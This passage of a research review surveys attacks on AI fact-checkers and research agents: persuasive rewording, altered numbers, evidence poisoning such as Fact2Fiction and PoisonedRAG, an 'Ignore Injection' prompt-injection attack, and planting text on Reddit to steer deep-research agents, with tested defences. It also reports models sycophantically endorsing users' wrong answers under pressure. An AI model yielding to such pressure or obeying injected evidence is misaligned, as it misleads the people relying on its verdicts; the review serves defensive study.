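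Casual wording did little harm when the checker had the correct evidence, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that it mainly disrupts search.

Most of the errors from random persuasive wording were on true claims. The checker wrongly rejected 39% of the true FEVER claims it had previously judged correctly, but accepted only 7% of the false ones. The figures for FEVEROUS were 45% and 4%. A system like this could therefore harm people who post true claims in persuasive language more than it helps people who spread false ones.

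The last row of the table probably overstates the danger. An attacker would need to query the checker to find the most damaging rewording of each claim. Some rewordings were also faulty. In a sample of 450, 8.2% could no longer be verified and 1.6% had a different correct verdict. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of being faulty, 79% of claims would have at least one faulty rewording among the 15, and an attacker looking for errors would tend to choose it. The checker also could not answer "not enough evidence", which would have been the correct verdict for many of the faulty rewordings.

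In the search tests, random persuasive wording reduced the share of correct evidence in a keyword search's top five results by 17 percentage points on FEVER and 16 on FEVEROUS. The drops were 8 and 12 points for a search that compares meanings.

Leite and colleagues measured the search and checking stages separately, which shows where a defence is needed. Vague wording led the checker to accept 27% of false claims on average and reduced the share of correct evidence that keyword search found by 54 percentage points. Repeating parts of the claim led the checker to accept 17% of false claims but reduced the share of evidence found by only 6 points, so a better search engine would do little against repetition. The researchers did not run the two stages together, so the effect on a complete system is unknown.

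### Restating the claim before checking it

One possible defence is claim normalisation, in which a model restates the claim plainly before the system searches for evidence. *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023) applied this to messy social media posts. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) extends this to checking citations, and describes related methods that split a passage into separate statements or turn a question into a better search query.

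Normalisation should help against several of DECEIVE-AFC's techniques. A model could remove irrelevant details, simplify a double negative or replace an indirect description with a name. But it can't recover information that the claim no longer contains. If an attacker replaces an exact height with a vague one, the normalised claim will be vague too.

The restatement can also introduce errors. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) warns that ordinary summaries may leave out critical facts or add false ones. A system that did this would check a different claim from the one the user saw, so it should show the user the version it checked. None of these papers tests normalisation against DECEIVE-AFC or persuasive wording.

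A system could also check several wordings of the claim and compare the verdicts. If they disagree, it could answer "not enough evidence" or pass the claim to a person. This would catch attacks that depend on one exact phrasing. It would be less useful against vague wording, because every version would be based on the same vague claim. Each version would also need its own search.

A fact-checker that abstains avoids a wrong verdict but can still give an attacker part of what they want, because a false claim it would have labeled "refuted" could circulate without that label. Cen and colleagues therefore count any change away from "refuted" as a success for the attacker, provided the claim keeps its meaning.

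### Changing the numbers

Changing a number in a true claim can make it false while leaving the rest of the sentence intact. A checker fails if it still calls the claim true. This tests whether the checker compares the figures with the evidence or only notices that the claim and the evidence are about the same thing.

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered numbers in real claims in six ways and gave models the original evidence. GPT-5 correctly rejected 86% of originally true claims after the researchers changed the number and wrote it in words. It rejected only 33% when they made a percentage negative and 20% when they replaced the digits with "#" symbols. Some models treated negative numbers as typing errors and hidden digits as blanks to fill in.

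Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt helped, but it also made models less likely to accept true claims. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 16% to 68% on hidden digits, but fell from 62% to 44% on true claims that gave a range instead of an exact number.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026), Aarnes and Setty tried training models on altered claims instead. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on true claims, and on the same claims after they were altered to be false.

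| Model | Original true claims | New number in words | Random number | Negative number | Hidden digits | All altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 86.1% | 90.1% | 39.2% | 17.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86.4% | 69.6% | 87.0% | 27.3% | 8.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original claims only | 95.8% | 7.4% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original and altered claims | 93.2% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 97.7% |

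GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score understates how well it checks numbers. Hiding a claim's digits arguably makes the claim uncheckable rather than false, but the test counts only "false" as correct. Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro would score about 87%.

Training on original claims alone made the small model much worse at detecting altered numbers, probably because it learned what true claims look like instead of how to check them. Adding altered claims to the training data fixed this, and the improvement was largest when the new number was close to the original. But some types of alteration needed their own training examples. A model trained on every type except hidden digits got only 13% of the claims with hidden digits right.

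Training on altered claims made the model less accurate when the evidence changed instead. Aarnes and Setty tested the models on claims paired with a Wikipedia sentence from before or after a factual revision. The model trained on altered claims got 78.4% right, compared with 91.0% for the same model without the extra training. It often accepted figures that were only close, such as treating $24.9 million as evidence that a film had made more than $25 million. Training on changes to both claims and evidence brought accuracy to about 98% on both tests. A developer who trains a checker only against altered claims could therefore make it easier to mislead with altered evidence.

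These results come from single training runs in which the models always received the correct evidence, so they don't show how well the repair works when a search returns poor pages.

### Pressure in conversation

Chatbot users can reword questions as well as claims. In *The Illusionist's Prompt*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to make questions vaguer or more complicated while keeping their meaning. With the vaguer questions, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were factually accurate fell from 91.67% to 66.67%. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one twelfth, so the comparison may rest on as few as 12 questions.

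A user can also argue with the model's answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question, whereas some chatbot audits use leading ones. The user then insisted on a chosen answer three times. In some conversations the user also cited an authority, claimed that the model had agreed earlier, or made an emotional appeal.

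The table shows how often the models endorsed the user's answer at the end of a conversation, excluding conversations in which they had agreed from the start.

| Question | Endorsed the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle where one clue disproves the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle that needs several clues to disprove it | 29.7% |
| Exact value of something nobody can know | 8.0% |
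| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The models accepted a user's wrong answer mainly when they couldn't check it themselves. On the harder puzzles, they did so in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they couldn't. When Yang and colleagues retested two of the models with reasoning at its maximum, neither ever accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle or an equation.

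The type of argument made little difference. Repeating the answer without any argument succeeded 15.0% of the time across all questions. Eight kinds of faulty argument, including the appeal to authority and the invented agreement, averaged 12.9%, and emotional appeals averaged 13.2%. In 84% of the cases where a model ended up endorsing the answer, it had started doing so right after the user's first challenge.

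The result for well-known facts is reassuring, but people often ask chatbots about recent or obscure claims. Without search, a model may be no better at checking these than at checking a hard puzzle. The models also differed widely on questions without a checkable answer. Gemini 3 Flash asserted the user's figure for an unknowable quantity in 35.6% of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 never did. The study tested the models without search or system prompts, either of which could change the results.

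If a user pushes a model into a false answer, taking the claim back may not undo the effect. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared the probability a model gave to the false answer after the pressure stopped with the probability it gave in a fresh conversation. For example, if the probability was 5% in a fresh conversation and 20% after the user withdrew the claim, the remaining effect would be 15 percentage points.

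Shnaidman tested 14 combinations of model and dataset. Having the user retract the claim, issuing a system reset or asking the model to check itself restored normal behaviour in only two or three of them. Removing the earlier messages worked in all 14. Someone who has argued with a chatbot about a claim should therefore start a new conversation before asking it to check that claim again.

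## Planting false evidence for a fact-checker to find

An attacker can change the evidence a fact-checker's search finds without altering the claim or the model. In tests on two systems that split claims into parts, adding false passages equal to 1% of the stored evidence reversed more than 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. The researchers put those passages directly into the stored evidence, skipping the work of getting false pages into search results. Other experiments suggest that an attacker can avoid some of that work by adding text to popular forum pages.

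### Hiding true evidence and planting false evidence

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) divides attacks on a fact-checker's evidence by their aim. In camouflaging, the attacker alters true evidence so that the checker can't find or use it, and the verdict usually becomes "not enough evidence". In planting, the attacker supplies false evidence to get the opposite verdict. Wikipedia editors have done both by hand. Some deleted mentions of political scandals, and one changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

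Abdelnabi and Fritz automated both kinds of attack and tested them on FEVER claims, using a checker built on the small language model BERT. They hid evidence by swapping letters for lookalike characters, which a reader wouldn't notice, and planted evidence by rewriting true sentences to agree with a false claim. The table shows the checker's accuracy.

| Attack | Original sentences | Supported claims | Refuted claims |
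|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Lookalike characters | Replaced | 39.7% | 50.3% |
| Lookalike characters | Still present | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| Rewritten to agree with the claim | Replaced | not tested | 49.2% |
| Rewritten to agree with the claim | Still present | not tested | 51.2% |

Hiding evidence worked only when the altered sentences replaced the originals, but planting worked almost as well with the originals still there. In a stronger version of planting, the attacker generated several rewritten sentences and kept the most convincing, which lowered accuracy on refuted claims to 38.4%. Because planting doesn't require removing the originals, someone who can publish pages but can't edit other people's is better placed to plant evidence than to hide it. Such an attacker may now be able to hide evidence too, by adding what Wei and colleagues call "jamming" documents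 to a collection to make the correct evidence harder to reach or use.

True claims were harder to attack than false ones. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims to 150 true claims by hand and generated evidence for them, but the attack had limited success. In one case, three planted sentences named the wrong company as the distributor of the film *Soul Food*. The checker still rated the true claim as supported, and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. The researchers suspect that the checker looked for any sentence that agreed with the claim and gave too little weight to contradicting ones. If so, one planted sentence could be enough to support a false claim, but a true claim would stay supported as long as the true sentence was still in the evidence. Some of the generated evidence also agreed with the true claim by mistake, which weakened the attack.

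This asymmetry may not apply to newer systems. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI research agents by adding one made-up dataset to a genuine one. The agents reported the false finding without caveat in 49.56% of runs, and pushing their conclusions in either direction worked equally well. Analysing data is a different task from checking claims, but the result suggests that the asymmetry was specific to the older checker.

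### Fact2Fiction

Splitting a claim into sub-claims protects a checker against simple attempts to plant false evidence. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A system that splits the claim might search for who first published the letter and find that it came from Scoopertino, a satirical website. False passages that only repeat that Connery wrote the letter don't identify its publisher, so they are less likely to appear in the search results or affect the verdict.

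Fact2Fiction gets around this by splitting the claim too. A language model predicts which sub-claims the system will check and what it will search for. The model then plans a false answer to each sub-claim, keeping the answers consistent, and writes short passages to support them.

An attacker can learn which sub-claims matter most, and therefore what to contradict, from the justification the system gives so that readers can check its verdict. One system refuted a claim that New Zealand's Food Bill bans gardening, and explained that the bill didn't restrict personal gardening. An attacker who reads this knows that the verdict depends on whether the bill restricts gardening and that a sub-claim about the public's reaction hardly matters.

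He and colleagues used claims from AVeriTeC to test the attack on DEFAME, InFact (which won the first AVeriTeC competition) and a simple system that searches for the whole claim without splitting it. For each system, they used only claims that it had correctly judged to be supported or refuted, which left 265 to 274 claims. Each claim had its own store of evidence, averaging about 823 passages, so 1% is about eight passages. The table compares Fact2Fiction with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that writes false passages about the claim as a whole.

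| System | Planted passages, relative to genuine ones | Verdict reversed by PoisonedRAG | Verdict reversed by Fact2Fiction | Any wrong verdict after Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1% | 42.4% | 43.4% | 68.3% |
| DEFAME | 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
| InFact | 1% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| Simple | 8% | 57.4% | 65.7% | 85.3% |
| DEFAME | 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 74.7% |
| InFact | 8% | 45.3% | 59.9% | 77.0% |

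DEFAME and InFact resisted PoisonedRAG better than the simple system did, but at a 1% poisoning rate they had no clear advantage against Fact2Fiction. Some of the wrong verdicts may not be due to the attack. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini with a setting that makes its answers vary, and the test included only claims they had first judged correctly, so they would probably have misjudged a few on a second run even without the attack.

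A few planted passages could have a large effect because they closely matched the system's searches. At a planting rate of 1%, they made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved. They made up only 25% of what InFact retrieved, yet the attack reversed slightly more verdicts there than in DEFAME. False passages can therefore change the result without outnumbering the genuine ones.

The justification helped the attacker most when they could plant only a few passages. Fact2Fiction plants more passages for the sub-claims that the justification emphasises. When He and colleagues spread the passages evenly instead, success against InFact at a 1% poisoning rate fell from 46.0% to 33.6%, slightly below PoisonedRAG's rate. At 8%, the same change lowered success by only 3 points, because there were enough passages for every sub-claim. A developer could make the attack harder by withholding justifications, but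 readers would then have no way to judge the verdict.

He and colleagues also tried three defences, two of them in full tests at 1%.

- Rewording the claim before checking it lowered the share of reversed verdicts to 39.4% on both DEFAME and InFact.
- Removing groups of passages that were unusually similar to each other lowered it to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact. The same filter worked better against PoisonedRAG, whose passages are more alike. Even with the filter, DEFAME gave some kind of wrong verdict on 47.2% of claims.
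- Removing text that a language model finds improbable looked unpromising, because the planted passages read much like genuine ones.

### Accuracy as the share of false evidence rises

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured how quickly accuracy falls as false evidence replaces true evidence. They gave each checker three documents per claim and replaced none, one, two or all three with poisoned ones. The share replaced is the poison ratio, α. The benchmark has 638 claims on subjects from politics to medicine, and six possible verdicts: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and uncertain.

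They used four kinds of poisoned evidence:

- FakeGPT: fluent, misleading passages that a language model writes from scratch.
- PoisonedRAG: passages written to support a particular wrong verdict.
- Adaptive Tampering Attack (ATA): genuine documents with important details changed, such as dates, amounts or causes.
- Ignore Injection: text that poses as an official document and tells the model to disregard the other evidence, which is a form of prompt injection.

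ATA did the most damage on average. The table shows its effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the model judged each claim in a single step. The last column gives partial credit, deducting a quarter of the mark for each level the model's verdict is away from the correct one on the scale from false to true. An answer of "uncertain" gets no credit unless it is correct.

| α | Exact verdict correct | Points lost since the previous row | Score with partial credit |
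|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.7% | | 84.4 |
| 1/3 | 39.2% | 13.5 | 67.4 |
| 2/3 | 30.4% | 8.8 | 53.1 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.6 | 27.0 |

About half of the total loss came when the last genuine document was removed, so even one good document in three was useful. With none left, the model did worse than the 16.7% expected from picking one of six verdicts at random, because it was following the false documents. The partial scores also show that most of the original mistakes were near misses, such as "mostly false" instead of "false", but by the end most verdicts were far from the correct one.

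Wang and colleagues compared this single-step method, called Direct, with three others. RAFTS writes arguments for and against the claim before deciding, SAFE splits the claim into separate facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table gives each method's exact accuracy with GPT-5.4.

| Evidence | Direct | RAFTS | SAFE | STEEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 50.2% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 53.9% |
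| ATA, α = 1/3 | 38.7% | 9.2% | 16.8% | 32.9% |
| ATA, α = 2/3 | 33.2% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 17.1% |
| ATA, α = 1 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Ignore Injection, α = 1/3 | 40.9% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 52.5% |
| Ignore Injection, α = 2/3 | 7.5% | 17.1% | 13.2% | 53.3% |
| Ignore Injection, α = 1 | 1.9% | 14.6% | 2.8% | 42.8% |

STEEL largely ignored the injected instructions but not the altered facts. SAFE did worse than Direct on altered documents at every poison ratio. This fits Fact2Fiction's finding that splitting a claim into parts offers little protection once the false evidence covers those parts.

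One altered document lowered RAFTS's exact accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%, but that drop overstates the damage, because the method's score with partial credit fell only from 82.5 to 61.4. Many of its verdicts must have moved partway along the scale instead of reversing, which is understandable because RAFTS sets out both sides of conflicting evidence.

GPE replaces genuine documents instead of adding to them, so it both hides genuine evidence and plants false evidence. An attacker who can only publish new pages would first have to push the genuine ones out of the top results. The steep last part of the curve applies only if the attacker pushes out all of them.

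### Filtering out the false evidence

A checker could look for planted passages and remove them before reaching a verdict. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested filters on what they call label-flipping evidence. For each claim, a language model wrote five sentences intended to lead the checker to a wrong verdict. The sentences supported false claims, contradicted true ones and made half-true claims look entirely true or entirely false.

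They added these sentences only to the evidence used to train a small classifier, then tested it with clean evidence. The study therefore measures a kind of training-data poisoning. The training data might pair a claim labelled false with a sentence that appears to confirm it, so that the classifier learns the wrong connection between evidence and verdict.

On LIAR-RAW, a dataset with six verdicts, the planted sentences made up 7.4% of the training evidence and cut the classifier's F1 score from about 0.27 to 0.14. On RAWFC, which has three verdicts, they made up 3.1% and the score fell by about 0.04, from around 0.56. LIAR-RAW had both more verdicts and a higher share of planted sentences, so it's unclear which caused the larger drop. Qazi and colleagues combined the results for true and false claims, so their results don't show whether one kind was easier to flip.

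The GLAD filter takes the 20 sentences that a search returns for a claim and removes the ten that differ most from the rest in meaning and vocabulary. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, while removing ten at random would remove 50%. An older filter, RAGDefender, removed only 27% to 38%, which is worse than chance.

The researchers measured how much of the lost performance each filter restored:

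recovery = (score with filter − poisoned score) / (clean score − poisoned score)

In one LIAR-RAW test, poisoned evidence lowered the score from 0.266 to 0.133, and GLAD raised it to 0.239, recovering about 80% of the loss. GLAD made almost no difference on clean evidence, so a developer could leave it on all the time.

GLAD relies on most of the retrieved sentences being genuine and similar to each other. In the attack on DEFAME, most of the retrieved passages were false, so GLAD might have removed the true ones had it been used. The filter that He and colleagues tested instead treats very similar passages as suspicious. An attacker who knew which filter a system used could write passages to get past it, and Qazi and colleagues did not test GLAD against such an attacker.

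### Models that abstain and models that repeat

Once a false passage gets through, the result depends on the model. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, compared six models on general questions instead of claims, using five attacks that planted wrong answers. They recorded whether the model abstained, repeated a planted answer or gave any other response, which they call "confusion". The table averages their results over the five attacks. The first three columns of figures are for Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and the last is for MS MARCO, another set of search questions.

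| Model | Abstained | Confusion | Repeated a planted answer | Repeated a planted answer, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.4% | 9.4% | 90.2% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 10.2% | 89.4% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.7% | 6.7% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.4% | 6.1% | 53.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 5.1% |

On MS MARCO, every model except GPT-5-mini repeated the planted answer less often, mainly because confusion rose to between 36% and 41%. The three groups add up to 100%, so correct answers apparently count as confusion, and some of the responses in that group may have been right.

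GPT-5-mini rarely repeated a falsehood, but it also declined to answer most questions. Without results for the same questions on clean documents, we can't tell whether it detected a problem or would have abstained anyway.

The choice of model also affects how far the Fact2Fiction results apply. Fact2Fiction mainly tested GPT-4o-mini, which is neither the most nor the least easily misled model in this comparison. It reports that the attack also worked with Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but those models are old too. GPE is better evidence that the problem persists, since altered documents misled the newer GPT-5.4.

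Cui and Liu mainly aimed to find the text responsible for a model's wrong answer. Their software hides one retrieved document at a time and runs the model again. When hiding a document changes the answer, the software repeats the process with sentences and then phrases. An operator can then delete a false phrase and keep the rest of the document. The method helps only after someone notices that the answer is wrong.

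### Getting false pages into search results

Most of these experiments skip the hardest part of a real attack. Wang and colleagues gave documents directly to the model, and He and colleagues put passages directly into the evidence store. On the open web, an attacker needs somewhere to publish, and a search engine then has to index the page and rank it highly. Fact2Fiction has a further limit. The attacker needs to read the system's justification before planting anything, so the attack can affect only later checks of the same claim.

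Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, show that an attacker could add text to a page that already ranks well, and so may not need to get a new page ranked. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Questions on the same topic often led an agent to the same Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to.

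The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open agents. They didn't change any real pages. When an agent's search returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search result. For an agent called Co-STORM, the page came up in 60.6% of runs, and the report mentioned the invented name in 50.6% of those:

0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

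So about 31% of all Co-STORM's reports included it. The figures for the other two agents were 37% and 22%.

Adding a restaurant to a list of recommendations is easier than reversing a verdict, because no other source contradicts the addition. The risk also depended on the topic. For questions about weight-loss supplements, hardly any editable pages came up repeatedly, perhaps because official health pages filled the results. In a later test with a more varied set of 460 supplement questions, the agent recommended an invented compound 10% of the time.

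Commercial systems also differ in how often they cite pages with user-written content, which made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on either system without publishing false text. They also didn't test how long such text would survive moderation, but they cite an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that nobody exposed for more than a decade. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forum's pages.

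Given these results, the objection is strong for well-documented claims but much weaker for new or obscure ones. An attacker trying to change a verdict on the height of the Eiffel Tower would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages. In a data void, where little has been written about a claim, a few forum comments might be most of what a search finds.

### Judging where evidence comes from

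A checker could consider where a passage came from and who published it, rather than looking for suspicious wording. Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend giving models this information and using several independent sources.

Suppose a search returns five pages, and one group planted four of them. A checker that counts pages finds a four-to-one majority for the false claim, while one that counts publishers finds a tie. But counting publishers works only if the checker can tell that the four pages share an origin, which is difficult if the group uses four unrelated-looking websites, as a propaganda network might. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) proposes a defence that treats agreement between sources as a sign of reliability, and describes how planted documents that confirm each other can get past it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) includes this problem in its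 hardest tests, where false pages come with ratings, certifications and reports that seem to support them.

A checker could also trust some kinds of source less than others, but it would then lose accurate information from them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of false statements in the stored memories of AI assistants, points out that labeling content by its origin gives harmless content the same label as false content from the same channel. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content, the average quality rating of Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they caution that the rating isn't very sensitive to the choice of sources. Blocking such sites may suit fact-checking better than restaurant recommendations, but it would still cause problems when the claim is about what somebody posted, because the post is the best evidence.

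A rule that favours official-looking pages could help an attacker who imitates one. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave research agents documents that supported false conclusions. How often the agents adopted those conclusions depended substantially on how authoritative the source appeared and on the document's style. Neither the document's search rank nor adding more documents after the first made much difference.

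The same study found that models consistently identified the documents as misleading when asked to check them separately, but agents could adopt the false conclusions during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The study therefore recommends checking evidence when it enters an agent's notes and again when the agent writes its conclusion.

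Abdelnabi and Fritz also suggest comparing the details of passages that support the same claim. The planted sentences about *Soul Food* agreed on the wrong company but gave three different release dates. This comparison would be less effective against Fact2Fiction, which plans its false answers together to avoid contradictions. It would also miss a set of accurate passages chosen to mislead, because they contain no errors.

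## Misleading a model with evidence that survives checking

A fact-checker can verify every statement in its evidence and still reach a wrong verdict, because true statements can suggest something false. When researchers used only truthful posts to promote rumours, 12 of 14 language models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. False evidence that is hard to refute can also mislead models, and so can several reports that look independent but come from one source. The defences tested so far make models more cautious but can also make them reject true claims.

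### True posts and unsupported conclusions

In the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the gunmen killed people inside the magazine's offices before the police officer Ahmed Merabet died. Suppose one post says that Merabet was present when the attack began, and another says that he has died. A reader might wrongly conclude that he was the first victim, though neither post says so.

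Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether models make this kind of mistake. They took 1,090 rumours from six news events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, copies of GPT-4.1-mini wrote a short feed of posts based on real tweets about the event, leaving out any tweet that stated the rumour. One copy checked that the posts matched the tweets and rated how strongly they suggested the rumour, and the others revised the posts.

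Each model read the feed and reported its conclusions before seeing the rumour. The researchers then showed the model the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. Acceptance ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. None of the models is from the latest generation, so current ones may do better. Some of the rumours were unverified, not false, so the test measures how often models accept unsupported claims rather than false ones.

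The feeds caused most of the acceptance. In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B judged 6.3% of rumours true without a feed and 60.3% with one. Repeated revision also increased acceptance. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the acceptance rate was 77.0% with the full process and 26.8% when a single model wrote the feed in one step.

Asking more models did not solve the problem. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted 60% to 75% of rumours, depending on the model family. A separate model that read the feed and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. All five copies had read the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool.

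### Looking for a post that establishes the claim

Hu and colleagues first tried to detect misleading feeds by measuring how much each post, shown alone, changed a model's answer. These effects varied more in misleading feeds than in ordinary reporting. But they varied just as much in feeds that properly supported their conclusion, and a detector based on this variation would have flagged 81% to 100% of those feeds.

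Their second detector, Grounded Monitor, checks whether any single post would establish the claim if the post were accurate. For example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals suggest that an airport has closed, while an official closure notice establishes it. A model sorts the posts, and the monitor calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

promotion = (g + s − u) / (n/2, rounded up)

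Here g is the number of posts that establish the claim, s the number that only suggest it, u the number that count against it, and n the total. The monitor limits the result to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5 and g is zero. In a feed of seven posts, if four suggest the claim and one counts against it, the result is 3/4 and the alarm goes off.

The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and only 4.4% of feeds made of ordinary posts in time order. This was an easy comparison, because nobody had chosen the ordinary posts to support a claim. The researchers also built feeds for 80 true claims in the same way as for the rumours. Only 38.8% of those feeds contained a post that established the claim, and their average promotion score was 0.889. These figures imply that the alarm went off for between 39% and 61% of the true claims.

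Four small open models then judged the claims again. They received a warning whenever the alarm went off and could answer "uncertain". Their accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In a version with fictional names, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points, to between 68.3% and 76.8%. However, 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour. A program that rejected every claim would have scored 66.4%. The models scored lower with real names than with fictional ones, so much of the improvement may have come from accepting fewer claims of any kind.

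### Fabricated evidence that is hard to refute

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) studies false evidence that is difficult to disprove from memory. Its test, MisBelief, contains 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, each with three pieces of fabricated evidence. GPT-4.1 drafted the evidence, then criticised and revised it over several rounds to remove conflicts with well-known facts. The final versions implied the claim without stating it, and some cited a broadcaster or journal by name.

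Models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The table shows average ratings for the hardest third of the claims, which stayed closest to the original articles. The last column shows the ratings with the researchers' defence added, a warning written by GPT-4.1.

| Model | No evidence | First draft | After three revisions | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
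| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 | not tested |

The first drafts had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. The revised evidence raised ratings by an average of 93%. The effect also depended on the subject. GPT-5's average rating for the hardest claims reached 4.08 for sport but only 3.21 for health, perhaps because developers train models to be more careful about health.

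Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous. In Yang and colleagues' tests of conversational pressure, reasoning had protected models from accepting wrong answers to puzzles, but a puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer. A model can't determine by reasoning alone whether a television station really broadcast an interview. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the evidence is consistent than to whether it is true.

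They also argue that larger models are more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-72B gave higher ratings than Qwen2.5-32B. But the larger model's ratings were already higher without evidence, and adding evidence raised them by only 1.29 points, compared with 1.79 for the smaller model.

The test probably overstates the danger to a fact-checker that can search. The models could not look up the reports cited in the evidence, and were instructed to judge the claim from the evidence provided. A checker that searched for the interview and didn't find it would have a reason for doubt.

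The defence, Deceptive Intent Shielding, has a second model read the evidence before the first model judges the claim. The second model describes what the evidence seems meant to make people believe and puts a warning in front of it. This reduced average belief by between 8.4% and 40.9%, depending on the models involved. GPT-4.1 wrote the most effective warnings, but it had also written the false evidence, so it may have been unusually good at recognising that evidence. Even with those warnings, models believed the hardest claims more than they had with no evidence.

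### Several false articles that seem to agree

False reports can also appear to confirm each other. Lu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *The Corroboration Illusion* with three systems that forecast events from news, built on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The systems answered 500 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Lu and Zhang added fabricated articles to the 17.4 million that the systems searched, a form of evidence poisoning.

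With one fabricated article per question, 56% of one forecaster's eligible predictions crossed the 50% line in the direction the researchers wanted, and with ten articles, 89% did. Some of these changes had other causes, since about 12% of predictions crossed the line when the researchers just reran the same forecaster. Five balanced articles also changed many predictions. After subtracting that effect, the researchers found that five one-sided articles raised the share that crossed the line by 41 to 54 percentage points, depending on the forecaster and the direction.

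The publisher's name made almost no difference. The same articles raised the predicted probability by about 0.21 whether they carried the names of major news agencies or obscure websites.

One forecaster with extra safeguards was instructed to rely on how often such events usually happen and to discount speculative reports. It also kept at most five articles, all highly relevant, while the standard version kept up to ten. These safeguards made its probabilities more accurate when nobody interfered. But five false articles pushing towards "yes" raised its predictions by 0.22 after subtracting the effect of balanced articles, compared with 0.18 for the standard version.

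The stricter filter probably backfired because the false articles closely matched the questions. Their average relevance rating was 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles, so the filter mostly removed genuine ones. It kept at most five articles, of which an average of 3.7 were false, while the standard version kept at most ten, of which an average of 4.1 were false. Lu and Zhang changed the instructions and the filter together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

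All three systems were weak forecasters. Only 15% of the events happened, and always predicting 15% would have given a smaller average error than any of them achieved with search and no attack. Stronger systems might rely less on each article.

Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median helped when there was one false article. When there were five, they were usually in the majority, and 52% of predictions still crossed the threshold.

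### Why a copy adds nothing

Bayes' rule shows how much a second report should count. If the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, then

new odds = old odds × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

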